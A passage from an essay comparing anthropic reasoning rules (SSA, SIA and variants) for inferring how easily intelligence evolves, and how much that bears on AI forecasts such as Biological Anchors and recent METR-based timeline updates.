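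Someone who uses SSA can still reject the premise that people with the same facts must agree. Bostrom accepts that Adam and an outsider should disagree about the wounded deer. On this view, the star-beings have learned something from finding a civilisation nearby, since they might have found an empty planet, but we have not learned the same thing from our own existence. Neal's argument shows that neutrality requires this kind of disagreement, but someone who already accepts it in Adam's case has no new reason to give up neutrality.

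### Evidence about a single step

Even under full non-indexical conditioning, our existence may tell us little about any one stage of evolution. Neal considers a model in which other species can prevent ours from arising, or can reveal themselves to us. The probability that somebody with your memories exists is then proportional to:

p × exp(−fpV)

Here p is the chance that someone like you arises if nobody interferes. It combines the chances of planet formation, the origin of life and every later step. The factor f reflects how often species spread or send signals, and V measures how much opportunity they have had to reach us. As in Kipping's model of probes, very high values of p get less weight because they imply a sky full of other species or their signals.

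Neal then considers one component of p, the chance that single-celled life gives rise to multicellular life. He gives it a prior average of 11.1 per cent, with a range of about 4 to 25 per cent, and lets p as a whole vary over about five orders of magnitude. If species can't interfere with one another, the fact that you exist raises the average to 13.7 per cent. The average rises only to 11.6 per cent when V is 1, and stays at 11.1 per cent when V is 10.

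The change is small partly because the prior for this step is narrow, and partly because, once there is an upper limit on p, the other components can raise it to that limit without any change in this one. A biologist who is confident that one particular step is hard could therefore accept Neal's rule and hardly change her mind about that step, as long as she is much less sure about the others.

### Adding a selection step

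Brewer and colleagues start from Neal's rule but reject its confidence that life is abundant. In their own rule, *full indexical conditioning*, Alice's evidence has two parts. The first is that Alice exists, with all her memories, and the second is that she is the observer selected from everyone in her reference class. By the product rule of probability:

P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected, given that she exists)

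Suppose the universe contains M observers, each with a tiny chance ε of being Alice. The first factor is then Mε, and the second is 1/M. If M is at least 1, their product is ε, however large M is, and if M is zero, Alice can't exist and the product is zero. We don't know M, so we average over its possible values, which gives:

ε × P(M is at least 1) = ε × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

The ε is the same for every hypothesis and cancels. What remains is the formula that SSA gave with a narrow class, so Easy and Hard again finish almost level. (Brewer and colleagues write p as the chance that life arises at a site times the chance that it leads to conscious observers, but in the million-planet example every site already has life.)

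To explain the selection step, they describe a computer simulation in which beings may or may not arise. If any do, the program picks one at random and prints its details. You would get one printout whether the simulation produced ten civilisations or 100,000, so you can't tell from the printout how many there were. If the program instead printed the details of every being, it would produce 10,000 times as many printouts under Easy, and someone who knew only that they were the subject of one should reason as SIA prescribes.

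As with Olum's two experiments, the disagreement is about which of these programs resembles our situation. Not knowing which observer we are justifies the 1/M once we know how many observers there are, but it doesn't justify assuming that exactly one selection takes place however many there are. Brewer and colleagues' main argument for this rule over Neal's is that his leads to the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion, so someone undecided about that conclusion can't settle the matter by adopting their rule.

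Full indexical conditioning also leads to the Doomsday Argument, because the selection step divides by the total number of humans, as SSA does. Brewer and colleagues accept this as mild evidence against very large populations. They also accept that if Alice found herself the last human alive, she should take it as evidence that fewer people had lived before her.

### Does the reference class still matter?

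Brewer and colleagues argue that, under their rule, the choice of reference class doesn't affect any substantive conclusion as long as the class is large enough for the question. If they are right, this is a large advantage over SSA. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and wants to learn about populations. If her class is everyone in the United Kingdom, her chance of being Welsh is the Welsh fraction of the UK population. If her class is everyone in the world, her chance is that same fraction multiplied by the UK's fraction of the world population. With the larger class she learns the same thing about the Welsh fraction of the UK, and also something about the UK's share of the world.

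We can test this claim on the wide class of conscious animals. With the narrow class, the only factor is the chance that any civilisation exists, which is almost the same under Easy and Hard. The wide class adds a second factor, the civilised share of all conscious beings. If every living planet has the same number of animals, this share is proportional to p, so Alice can't set it aside as a separate unknown, as she could with the UK's share of the world. It is evidence about p and shifts the odds from even to 10,000 to 1.

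Brewer and colleagues themselves state, in an appendix on likelihoods that are products of several unknowns, that one can deal with each unknown separately if their priors are independent, but that otherwise the other unknowns contribute an extra term. Here p and the civilised share depend completely on each other, so the choice of class still matters for the question of how easily intelligence evolves.

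How much the choice of reference class matters depends on where the difficulty lies. Suppose that animals arise on only one living planet in 10,000 under Hard but on every living planet under Easy, and that under both, one in ten planets with animals produces a civilisation. The civilised share is then the same under Hard and Easy, so the wide class is neutral too. It favours Easy by 10,000 to 1 only if the difficulty lies between animals and civilisations, which is the stage that matters most to someone who wants to know how hard it is to get from an animal brain to a human one.

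Requiring a large enough class doesn't restore neutrality either. To learn what fraction of the UK is Welsh, Alice needs a class that includes the whole of the UK. Similarly, to learn what fraction of living planets produce civilisations, she would need a class with members on every living planet, and such a class favours Easy. Brewer and colleagues could reply that their calculation concerns the chance that observers exist at all, not a fraction of a population. But they deliberately leave the meaning of "conscious observers" vague because they expect the boundary not to matter, and in this case the boundary changes the answer by a factor of 10,000.

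### Weighting possible universes

In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, the philosopher Feraz Azhar and the physicists Alan Guth and Mohammad Hossein Namjoo (2026) develop a rule for testing theories of universes much larger than the part we can see. They call an observer at a single moment an *observer-instant*, and everything she believes at that moment about herself and her surroundings her *subjective state*. A theory usually allows many possible universes and gives each a probability. The rule uses a long list of these universes, in which each appears in proportion to its probability. Under the rule, you reason as if your present observer-instant were drawn at random from all the observer-instants in the listed universes that share your subjective state.

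Their example is a theory that allows two universes. The first has a probability of one third and contains one person in your state, who will have a heart attack within a day. The second has a probability of two thirds and contains two such people, one of whom will have a heart attack. A typical list of three universes would contain one of the first kind and two of the second. Those three universes would contain five people in your state, three of whom will have heart attacks, so your risk is 60 per cent. If you weighted the universes by probability alone, ignoring how many people in your state each contains, you would put it at 67 per cent.

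Each universe's weight is its probability under the theory multiplied by the number of observer-instants in your state. This is the SIA formula with observer-instants in place of observers. If a theory implied that a random event in the early universe made intelligence either easy or hard to evolve, with equal chances, we should favour Easy by 10,000 to 1. Azhar and colleagues also agree with Elga on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, giving heads a probability of one third.

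Yet they deny that this commits them to SIA, which they reject because of the Presumptuous Philosopher. They count observers only when comparing the universes that a single theory allows. To compare rival theories, they use Bayes' rule with new observations, and a theory doesn't become more probable just because it implies more observers. Our existence isn't a new observation, so it doesn't shift the odds between Easy and Hard if those are rival theories.

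Easy and Hard look more like rival theories. The chance that a living planet produces a civilisation presumably follows from chemistry and natural selection, and biologists don't know what it is. But the distinction is too slight to support a difference of 10,000 to 1, because anyone can combine two rival theories into one that gives each a 50 per cent chance. In God's Coin Toss, if a fair coin decides the number of rooms, the rule favours a thousand rooms over ten by 100 to 1. If instead two prophets disagree about how many rooms God made, and you trust them equally, the rule favours neither, even though your uncertainty is the same in both cases.

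The main argument for the rule is that it maximises the expected fraction of observers who reach correct conclusions. One example, which Azhar and colleagues take from the physicist Alexander Vilenkin, works like Bostrom's dungeon but with white and black hats instead of blue and red cells. In a second example, many observers measure the same quantity with an error of about 1 per cent. Observers who assume that they are typical have a 95 per cent chance of getting within 2 per cent of the true value. If they instead assume that their own measurements run 10 per cent too high, they correct for an error that isn't there, and their chance falls to about 3 in 10¹⁵.

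This is a good argument for treating yourself as typical of the people in your state in one known universe, but it doesn't tell you how to compare universes with different populations. In God's Coin Toss, if everyone guesses tails, they are all right when the coin lands tails and all wrong when it lands heads, so the expected fraction of correct guesses is one half. It is also one half if everyone guesses heads. Guessing tails is better only if we count the number of people who are right, which means counting possible people as SIA does.

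Azhar and colleagues therefore give a separate argument for counting observers across universes. To apply it to the million planets, we can imagine that somebody outside the universe has numbered the civilisations, from 1 to 10 under Hard and from 1 to 100,000 under Easy. The argument assumes that if you knew which hypothesis was true, you should think yourself equally likely to have any of the available numbers. It also assumes that if you knew your number was 7 but not which hypothesis was true, you should stay at even odds, because both hypotheses include a civilisation number 7. Together these assumptions imply that "Hard is true and I am number 7" is as probable as "Easy is true and I am number 7", and likewise for every other number from 1 to 10. Easy has another 99,990 numbers, each equally probable, so it is 10,000 times as probable as Hard.

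The argument is valid, but someone who uses SSA would reject the second assumption. To them, learning that your number is 7 is like learning that your room is one of the first ten, and it favours Hard by 10,000 to 1. The even odds come from already reasoning as SIA prescribes.

Azhar and colleagues set aside the measure problem and expect their rule to work in an infinite universe once that problem is solved. But the solution could affect more than the ratio between two infinite numbers of civilisations. Some cosmological theories predict *Boltzmann brains*, which form by chance from random fluctuations, with false memories, and usually dissolve almost at once. The choice of measure can affect whether they outnumber evolved observers. If they do, nearly everyone in your subjective state is a Boltzmann brain. Their number doesn't depend on how easily intelligence evolves, so the rule leaves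 Easy and Hard about equally likely.

Azhar and colleagues would discard any theory with this consequence because, if it were true, we would almost certainly be Boltzmann brains and couldn't trust any of our science, including the theory. They don't claim to have shown that such a theory is false.

### Life as old evidence

If we already know a piece of evidence, its probability seems to be 1 under every hypothesis, so it can't support any of them. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out this *problem of old evidence* in 1980. Astronomers had known about a slow turning of Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it with general relativity, yet physicists rightly count it as strong evidence for his theory. The usual solution is to ask how probable the evidence would have been to someone who didn't yet know it.

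In *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, Whitmire applies this solution to the origin of life, or abiogenesis, which is why he judges its probability from before life began. His calculation has three steps:

1. As in Carter's argument about intelligence, two unrelated times are unlikely to be similar, so life usually begins either much faster than planets become uninhabitable or much more slowly.
2. If it begins much faster, the probability that life would arise on Earth was about 1. If it begins much more slowly, the probability was less than 1/10.
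3. With equal priors, the probability of the fast hypothesis is at least 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.

The figure of 0.91 comes from the mildest version of the slow hypothesis, in which life usually takes about ten times as long as a planet stays habitable. If it took a million times as long, the same method would make the fast hypothesis almost certain.

Whitmire supports the method with an analogy in which a couple has an 85 per cent chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1 per cent chance with it. If you initially thought it equally likely that your parents did or didn't use contraception, your existence should make you 99 per cent confident that they didn't. The conclusion is correct, but users of SSA and SIA both accept it. Couples of both kinds exist, and most people are children of couples who used no contraception. The equivalent case for planets would be a universe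 known to contain both easy and hard planets, in which we ask which kind Earth is.

Easy and Hard are hypotheses about all living planets, so the analogy matches them only if conception is either easy for every couple or hard for every couple. Whitmire offers a second version of this kind and gets the same 0.91. But with enough couples, children would be born in either case, and every child's parents would have managed to conceive. SSA and SIA disagree about this version just as they disagree about planets, so this version of the analogy supports neither side.

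Judging the probability from before life began therefore solves the problem of old evidence but doesn't remove the selection effect. Earth still wouldn't be a planet chosen in advance, just as the same change of viewpoint wouldn't alter why the friend with a million coins showed us that particular one.

Azhar and colleagues also discuss old evidence, and suggest imagining the time just before anyone discovered it. This works for Mercury, because astronomers once didn't know about its orbit. But nobody on Earth has ever been in a position to wonder whether life would arise here, so we would have to take the view of an imaginary outsider. SSA and SIA disagree about whether we may reason as if we were such an outsider, looking at a planet chosen in advance.

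Whitmire mentions other things we can infer from our existence, such as that no asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago. Carter could agree, because nobody on Earth would be here if one had. Whitmire also suggests that SIA, which he calls controversial, might be a further reason to expect life to begin quickly. But he already uses the chance that life arises on one particular planet, which gives the fast hypothesis the same advantage that SIA would. Applying SIA as well would count the same evidence twice.

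If we used the method for intelligence and ignored when intelligence appeared, it would favour Easy over Hard by 10,000 to 1, as SIA does. Whitmire's fast hypothesis goes further than Easy, since it implies that intelligence evolves on nearly every suitable planet, but the date is strong evidence against it. Suppose that intelligence takes on average either a tenth of Earth's 5.6-billion-year habitable period (the fast hypothesis) or ten times that period (the slow one). The probability density for intelligence arising after 4.5 billion years, as it did here, is nearly 30 times higher under the slow hypothesis, even without correcting for any selection effect.

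That result depends on how slow the slow hypothesis is. If intelligence took a thousand times the habitable period on average, the fast hypothesis would be favoured again, by about 3 to 1. An average of 4.5 billion years fits the date about five times better than an average of ten habitable periods, but Whitmire's first step excludes it because it is similar to the habitable period. His assumption that unrelated times are rarely similar therefore matters much more for intelligence than for life. The assumption is also less secure for intelligence if, as Mills and colleagues argue, slow changes in Earth's atmosphere determined when complex animals could evolve.

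## How much does the answer change a forecast of AI?

SSA and SIA give very different odds that intelligence evolves easily. Those odds matter to a forecast of AI only if they bear on how easily engineers can build intelligence. According to step 3 of the evolutionary argument, they do, because if it was not hard for evolution to produce human intelligence, it is not extremely difficult for engineers to produce it in a machine.

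### From evolution to engineering

Neither rule supports step 3. Both use the fact that we evolved to assign probabilities to values of p, the chance that a living planet produces a civilisation, but p doesn't measure what engineers can do. Even someone who uses SIA and is certain of Easy needs a separate reason to think that engineers can do what evolution did.

Shulman and Bostrom say that optimism about human problem-solving in general, or about AI researchers in particular, needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that too much optimism makes the argument unnecessary. If engineers can solve problems that were extremely hard for evolution, they will probably succeed whether or not intelligence evolves easily.

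How hard something is to evolve can differ from how hard it is to engineer. Cells were copying themselves from simple chemicals billions of years before anything on Earth could play chess, but engineers built chess computers without first learning to build a machine that could copy itself from raw materials.

For the same reason, intelligence could be rare in the universe without AI being hard. Suppose cells with nuclei evolve on only one living planet in 10,000, and one in ten of those planets produces a civilisation. Then p is 1 in 100,000, as under Hard, but all the extra difficulty is in evolving the cells, which engineers don't need because their computers run on electricity. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about the molecules that supply cells with energy, whose evolution may have taken up much of the natural selection that has happened on Earth.

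A comment on the forum post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* mentions that neurons may have been the hard part of evolving intelligence. It is less clear whether engineers can bypass that difficulty. It would affect them only if the artificial neurons in their programs lack something essential. Shulman and Bostrom thought this possible in 2012, because computer models of neurons could have subtle flaws even though they predicted real neurons well.

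The forecaster therefore needs to know whether good algorithms for intelligence are rare, which is only one possible reason for a low p. If p is high, evolution must find such algorithms fairly easily. SIA favors a high p, so it supports the claim that they are not rare. If p is low, the obstacle could be in the algorithms or in the biology. Under SSA with a narrow reference class, the forecaster can learn almost nothing about either from the fact that we evolved.

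### Running evolution again

Engineers who couldn't design intelligence might still evolve it on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power it would take to repeat a billion years of evolution, somewhat longer than nervous systems have existed, in a single year. They count neurons instead of organisms, because testing a simulated animal means simulating its brain. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, they would have 10²⁴ between them, and another factor of ten allows for all other animals. (The humans alive at any time before farming had fewer than 10¹⁸.)

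Simulating a neuron takes between about one operation per second, if the model treats groups of neurons together, and about 10¹⁰, if it includes fine detail. Fitting a billion years into one year multiplies the work by 10⁹, so:

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × (1 to 10¹⁰) = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, so their lower figure is about a thousand times smaller than their inputs imply. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, and at that rate it would have taken more than a century to get from 10¹⁶ to even the lower figure.

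The estimate may be far too high, because natural selection is very inefficient from an engineer's point of view. It keeps producing lethal mutations, it keeps parasites and immune systems evolving against each other, and it favours intelligence only when the benefits outweigh drawbacks such as the brain's energy use and a slow childhood. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding this inefficiency might reduce the estimate by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings.

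It also assumes that simulating one planet is enough. If only a fraction p of living planets produce a civilisation, engineers would have to simulate 1/p planets on average for each success. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* proposes the same correction, multiplying the computation by 1/p.

The last two columns of the table convert the extra work into waiting time. They use two growth rates for effective computing power, meaning the computing power available for training AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective, gives 3.6-fold a year as the growth leading forecasters expected and 10.7-fold as the actual growth.

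| Hypothesis | Planets per success | Operations per second for a one-year run | Extra years at 3.6-fold growth | Extra years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every planet succeeds | 1 | 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 10 | 10³² to 10⁴⁵ | 1.8 | 1 |
| Hard | 100,000 | 10³⁶ to 10⁴⁹ | 9 | 5 |
| Very Hard | 1 billion | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵³ | 16 | 9 |
| Hard Intelligence | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰³¹ to 10¹⁰⁴⁴ | 1,800 | 970 |

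Neither rate can be expected to last for centuries, so on Hard Intelligence the method would never work. The difference between Easy and Hard matters much less. SIA favours Easy over Hard by 10,000 to 1, but an engineer who planned to rerun evolution and was wrong about which is true would face a delay of four to seven years. That is small beside the uncertainty of 13 orders of magnitude in the computing power needed to simulate even one planet.

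The multiplier can also overstate how much computation is needed. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) quotes a remark by John Schulman that many independent computations are much less useful than one long computation of the same total size. The hard-steps model shows how large the difference could be, though the following calculation isn't from the works cited. Suppose that p is 1 in 100,000 because five equally hard steps have to happen in order before the planet becomes uninhabitable. A simulated planet never has to become uninhabitable. If the engineers let it run for 17 times the usual period, it has an even chance of completing all five steps, so they need 17 times the computation instead of about 100,000 times. With a single hard step, a longer run doesn't reduce the computation needed, because it would have to be about 69,000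 times the usual length to give an even chance. More time doesn't help if something irreversible early in the planet's history has ruled out intelligence.

### Biological anchors

The best-known AI forecast to use such an estimate is a report that the researcher Ajeya Cotra circulated in 2020, usually called Biological Anchors. Cotra wanted to know when developers would be able to afford to train a *transformative* AI, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the computation required from six biological comparisons, or anchors, such as the amount a human brain performs in a lifetime. The evolution anchor was the total performed by all animals with neurons. As Ahuja and Schmidt set it out, she multiplied three rough figures:

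10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals alive at a time × 10⁴ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations

The third figure is about right for a nematode worm, which Cotra took as the average ancestor. (Astral Codex Ten gives the total as 10⁴⁵, but these inputs multiply to 10⁴¹.) Cotra's estimate is a total number of operations, not a rate, so it should be compared with the total for Shulman and Bostrom's one-year run. That total is between about 10³⁸ and 10⁵¹ operations, so the two estimates are compatible.

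Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 per cent and treated it as a soft upper limit, reasoning that engineers' methods should be at least as efficient as natural selection. But the calculation covers only the animals of one planet and does not adjust for planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence. If intelligence is rare, 10⁴¹ operations is what evolution used on a lucky planet, and evolution on a typical planet could use as many without producing intelligence.

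Ahuja and Schmidt report Ege Erdil's attempt to correct for this, which adds between zero and six orders of magnitude. The upper figure combines Schulman's remark with a model of Hanson's in which an expanding civilisation arises about once per 10²⁰ planets, after roughly six hard steps. For the lower figure, Erdil argues that everything important to general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, and that hard steps should be about 300 million years apart, so that period need not have included one. This argument is weak, because the arrival of beings like us could have been the last hard step, in which case the luck would have come in the part of evolution most relevant to building AI.

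Even six orders of magnitude would have been a modest change to Cotra's forecast. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said that her model's estimate of the computation required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. The forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks much too late for a reason unrelated to selection effects. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but they became three times as efficient. When a reviewer put measured growth rates into a later model of the same type, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten adds that dropping every anchor except one based on the human brain would hardly have changed the result.

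The evolution anchor is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Growth of 10.7-fold a year for six years multiplies that by 1.5 million, so training the leading models of 2026 with the methods of 2020 would have taken about 10²⁹ operations. (The actual number is smaller, probably 10²⁶ or 10²⁷, because the methods have improved.) Even 10²⁹ is only about a trillionth of the evolution anchor, yet these models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

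The anchor could still serve as a ceiling. Suppose a forecaster knows only that transformative AI will need between 10²⁹ operations and the ceiling, and gives each order of magnitude in between the same probability. If the ceiling is 10⁴¹, the chance that the next five orders of magnitude will be enough is 5/12, or 42 per cent. Under Hard, the ceiling rises to 10⁴⁶ and the chance falls to 29 per cent. Under Hard Intelligence, the chance falls to half of one per cent. But forecasters in 2026 also know how existing models perform, which is much better evidence than the distance to the ceiling.

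### Evidence from AI itself

Our existence didn't depend on the success of AI research. Computers might have stayed as poor at language and reasoning as they were in 1990, and people would still be here, writing about why the field had failed. Progress in AI is therefore like echolocation in bats: we could have looked and not found it. (The exception is AI that had already killed everyone, which nobody could observe.)

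Bayes' rule then works in the usual way under both assumptions. Suppose that some fraction of civilisations at our stage see AI advance as far as ours has, and that this fraction is larger if good algorithms are common. Under SSA, the fraction is the likelihood. Under SIA, we count the civilisations that see such progress, which multiplies the earlier count by the same fraction. AI progress therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor under either assumption, but it changes an SSA user's probability far more, because an SIA user was already nearly certain that good algorithms are common.

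The most direct recent evidence concerns whether AI can do AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining the developer Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR studied internal test results, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

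The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

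The fact that models contribute to research at all matters more than the exact speed-up for judging whether good algorithms are rare. If workable designs for intelligence were so rare that evolution needed extraordinary luck to find one, we would expect engineers' designs to stall well before they could help improve themselves. Some part of human ability may still depend on a rare design that the well-defined tasks in METR's data don't require.

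Forecasters have responded to METR's findings by predicting earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that progress in AI is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without help from AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

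Cotra has moved much further from her 2020 forecast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. These forecasts both draw on METR's estimate, so they don't independently confirm it, and a trend that has lasted about a year could still break. But they show how little forecasters now rely on evolution. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from models' research skill, the share of Anthropic's work that AI performs, and how much more productive AI makes Anthropic's staff. None of the methods they list starts from how long evolution took or how often it succeeds.

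### Learning from human text

One might object that AI progress shows less about algorithms than it seems, because language models learn from text that people wrote. An engineer who copied a human brain atom by atom would have built an intelligent machine without showing that brains are easy to evolve. Language models copy what brains produce rather than brains, but that text also exists only because evolution produced intelligence on Earth.

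Models learn from human writing, and evolution had no text to learn from. This seriously weakens AI progress as evidence about p, the chance that intelligence evolves on a living planet. Even if these models became as capable as any person, intelligence might still evolve on only one living planet in a billion. A child also learns to talk from far less language than a model needs, which suggests that brains have a way of learning that engineers haven't matched.

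A forecast of AI, though, depends on what engineers can do with the resources they have, including human text. If human text lets them bypass whatever was hard for evolution, the forecast doesn't depend on how hard that was. If it doesn't, the progress they have made is evidence that good algorithms aren't rare. In both cases, the choice between SSA and SIA matters less than it did before.

The objection still applies if text can take models only part of the way. They might do well at whatever people have written about at length and then stall, because going further requires a rare algorithm that they can't learn from text. Progress up to that point would look much the same whether good algorithms were rare or common. Developers also train models by rewarding correct solutions to problems, so the models don't need human solutions to copy. METR found no sign that improvement was coming to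 an end. But this training works best where a computer can check the answer, and much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

### An illustrative forecast

The effect on a forecast is easiest to see with numbers, all of them made up for illustration. Suppose that AI able to do any intellectual work will arrive by a certain date with probability 0.3 if good algorithms are rare and 0.8 if they are not. Before looking at any AI research, a forecaster thinks the two possibilities equally likely. Under SSA with a narrow reference class, the fact that we evolved leaves those odds alone, so the forecast is:

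0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

Suppose also that intelligence would be as rare as under Hard if the algorithms are rare, and as common as under Easy if they are common. SIA then favours common algorithms by 10,000 to 1, and the forecast is about 0.8. The choice of rule now changes the forecast by 0.25.

Now the forecaster learns how far AI research has come. Suppose this much progress has a probability of 0.95 if good algorithms are common and 0.05 if they are rare. The odds move by 19 to 1, which reduces the probability of rarity from 50 to 5 per cent for someone who uses SSA. The forecast becomes:

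0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.775

Under SIA it is still about 0.8, so the choice of rule now changes the forecast by only 0.025.

The result is different for someone who began with strong reasons to think that good algorithms are rare:

| Initial probability that good algorithms are rare | SSA, before AI progress | SSA, after AI progress | SIA, before or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.775 | about 0.8 |
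| 90% | 0.35 | 0.64 | about 0.8 |
| 99% | 0.305 | 0.38 | about 0.8 |

The choice of rule still changes the forecast a lot for someone in the bottom row. But very few people who have watched AI since 2020 can be in that position, unless they think the progress would have happened even if good algorithms were rare.

The objection about human text is a reason to think that models could have come this far even if good algorithms were rare. If text gave them a 0.3 probability of doing so in that case, their progress favours common algorithms by only about 3 to 1. Someone who started at even odds would then put the probability of rarity at 24 per cent and the forecast at 0.68, leaving a gap of 0.12 between the two rules.

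These calculations keep the figure of 0.3 fixed, although progress should raise it too. Models that already do useful research might reach the goal by the date even without the best algorithms. If the forecaster raised 0.3 to 0.6 and gave rarity a probability of 5 per cent, the forecasts under the two rules would be 0.79 and 0.8.

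## What should a forecaster do who is unsure which assumption is right?

The arguments over SSA and SIA leave both open to doubt. *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption*, which defends SIA, accepts that a real person should allow for being wrong about anthropic reasoning.

One way to allow for this is to work out the answer under each assumption and average the two, weighting each by the probability that the assumption is correct. Suppose the inhabitants of the million-planet example have ruled out Very Hard, and start out thinking Easy and Hard equally probable. Under SSA with a narrow reference class, the probability of Hard stays at 0.5, and under SIA it falls to 0.0001. If c is the probability that SIA is correct, then:

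P(Hard) = (1 − c) × 0.5 + c × 0.0001

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a biologist who starts out 99 per cent sure of Hard:

| Credence in SIA | P(Hard), starting from 50% | P(Hard), starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The forecaster's probability for Hard depends mostly on how sure they are of SIA, and hardly at all on how strongly SIA favours Easy. With even credence in the two assumptions, the first forecaster would still put Hard at 0.25 if SIA favoured Easy by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, because SSA's half of the average would stay the same. To put Hard as low as 1 in 5,000, starting from even priors, a forecaster has to be 99.98 per cent sure of SIA.

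### Does our existence favour SIA itself?

In this calculation, the forecaster bases their credence in SIA on philosophical arguments and doesn't update it on the fact that we exist. One might think our existence is evidence for SIA, since under SIA it is evidence for worlds with many observers.

A forecaster should turn each formula's weights into probabilities before combining them. Adding the raw weights first would almost eliminate any doubt about SIA as soon as the forecaster counted civilisations. With even priors, the SIA weights of Easy and Hard add up to 50,005, and the SSA weights to about 1. A forecaster who began with even credence in the two assumptions would then be 99.998 per cent sure of SIA, and would put Hard at 0.011 per cent.

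But the SIA weights are head counts, and only the ratios between them matter. Counting civilisations per planet instead of in total divides every SIA weight by a million without changing the SIA probabilities. The SIA weights then add up to only 0.05, so the same method favours SSA by 20 to 1 and puts Hard at 48 per cent. The method isn't measuring evidence, because its answer depends on the unit of counting. SSA also assumes that the reasoner exists, so it supplies no probability of existing to compare with the one from SIA.

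However, the two assumptions lead to different predictions about later discoveries. The following calculation isn't from the works cited. Suppose biologists make a discovery that is 10,000 times more probable under Hard than under Easy. The forecaster then uses Bayes' rule to raise the averaged probability of Hard from 25 per cent to 99.97 per cent. Credence in SIA falls from 50 per cent to 0.04 per cent, because a user of SIA had given Hard only one chance in 10,000.

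Critics of the Presumptuous Philosopher may welcome this, since a philosopher with some doubts about SIA would abandon it after losing a few bets. But it is odd for fossils to refute a rule of reasoning. A forecaster who averages can avoid this only by keeping the credence in SIA at 50 per cent and averaging again after the discovery, which gives 75 per cent for Hard, but then the averaged forecasts no longer follow Bayes' rule.

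### What the forecast is scored on

Another approach is to ask what makes a forecast good. Suppose one forecaster in each civilisation reports a probability x for Easy. They all have the same evidence and reason the same way, so they report the same x. Each scores ln x if Easy is true and ln(1 − x) if Hard is true. This logarithmic scoring rule is *proper* in ordinary cases, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

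There are 100,000 forecasters under Easy and an expected 10 under Hard. If we add up all their scores, the expected total is:

½ × 100,000 × ln x + ½ × 10 × ln(1 − x)

This is greatest where its derivative is zero, so 50,000/x = 5/(1 − x). The solution is x = 50,000/50,005, or 0.9999, which is the probability of Easy under SIA.

If we instead average the scores within each universe, the number of forecasters cancels. Ignoring the small chance that Hard produces no forecasters at all, the expected average is:

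½ × ln x + ½ × ln(1 − x)

Now the condition is 1/x = 1/(1 − x), so the best report is 0.5, as under SSA. The table compares these two reports with 0.75, the forecast of someone who averages the assumptions. Logarithmic scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Reported probability of Easy | Expected total score | Expected average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −34,661 | −0.69 |
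| 0.75 | −14,391 | −0.84 |
| 0.9999 | −51 | −4.61 |

The averaged forecast is best for someone who cares equally about the average score and the total score divided by 50,005, the expected number of forecasters. Without that division, the total would dominate the average, just as the head counts dominated the SSA weights. For someone who cares about only one of the two measures, the averaged forecast isn't the best.

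*Anthropics and Fermi* uses this method to ask whether there are aliens in our galaxy, and concludes that neither way of combining the scores is better. Azhar and colleagues base their argument on the expected fraction of observers who are right. It doesn't favour universes with more observers because it uses an average.

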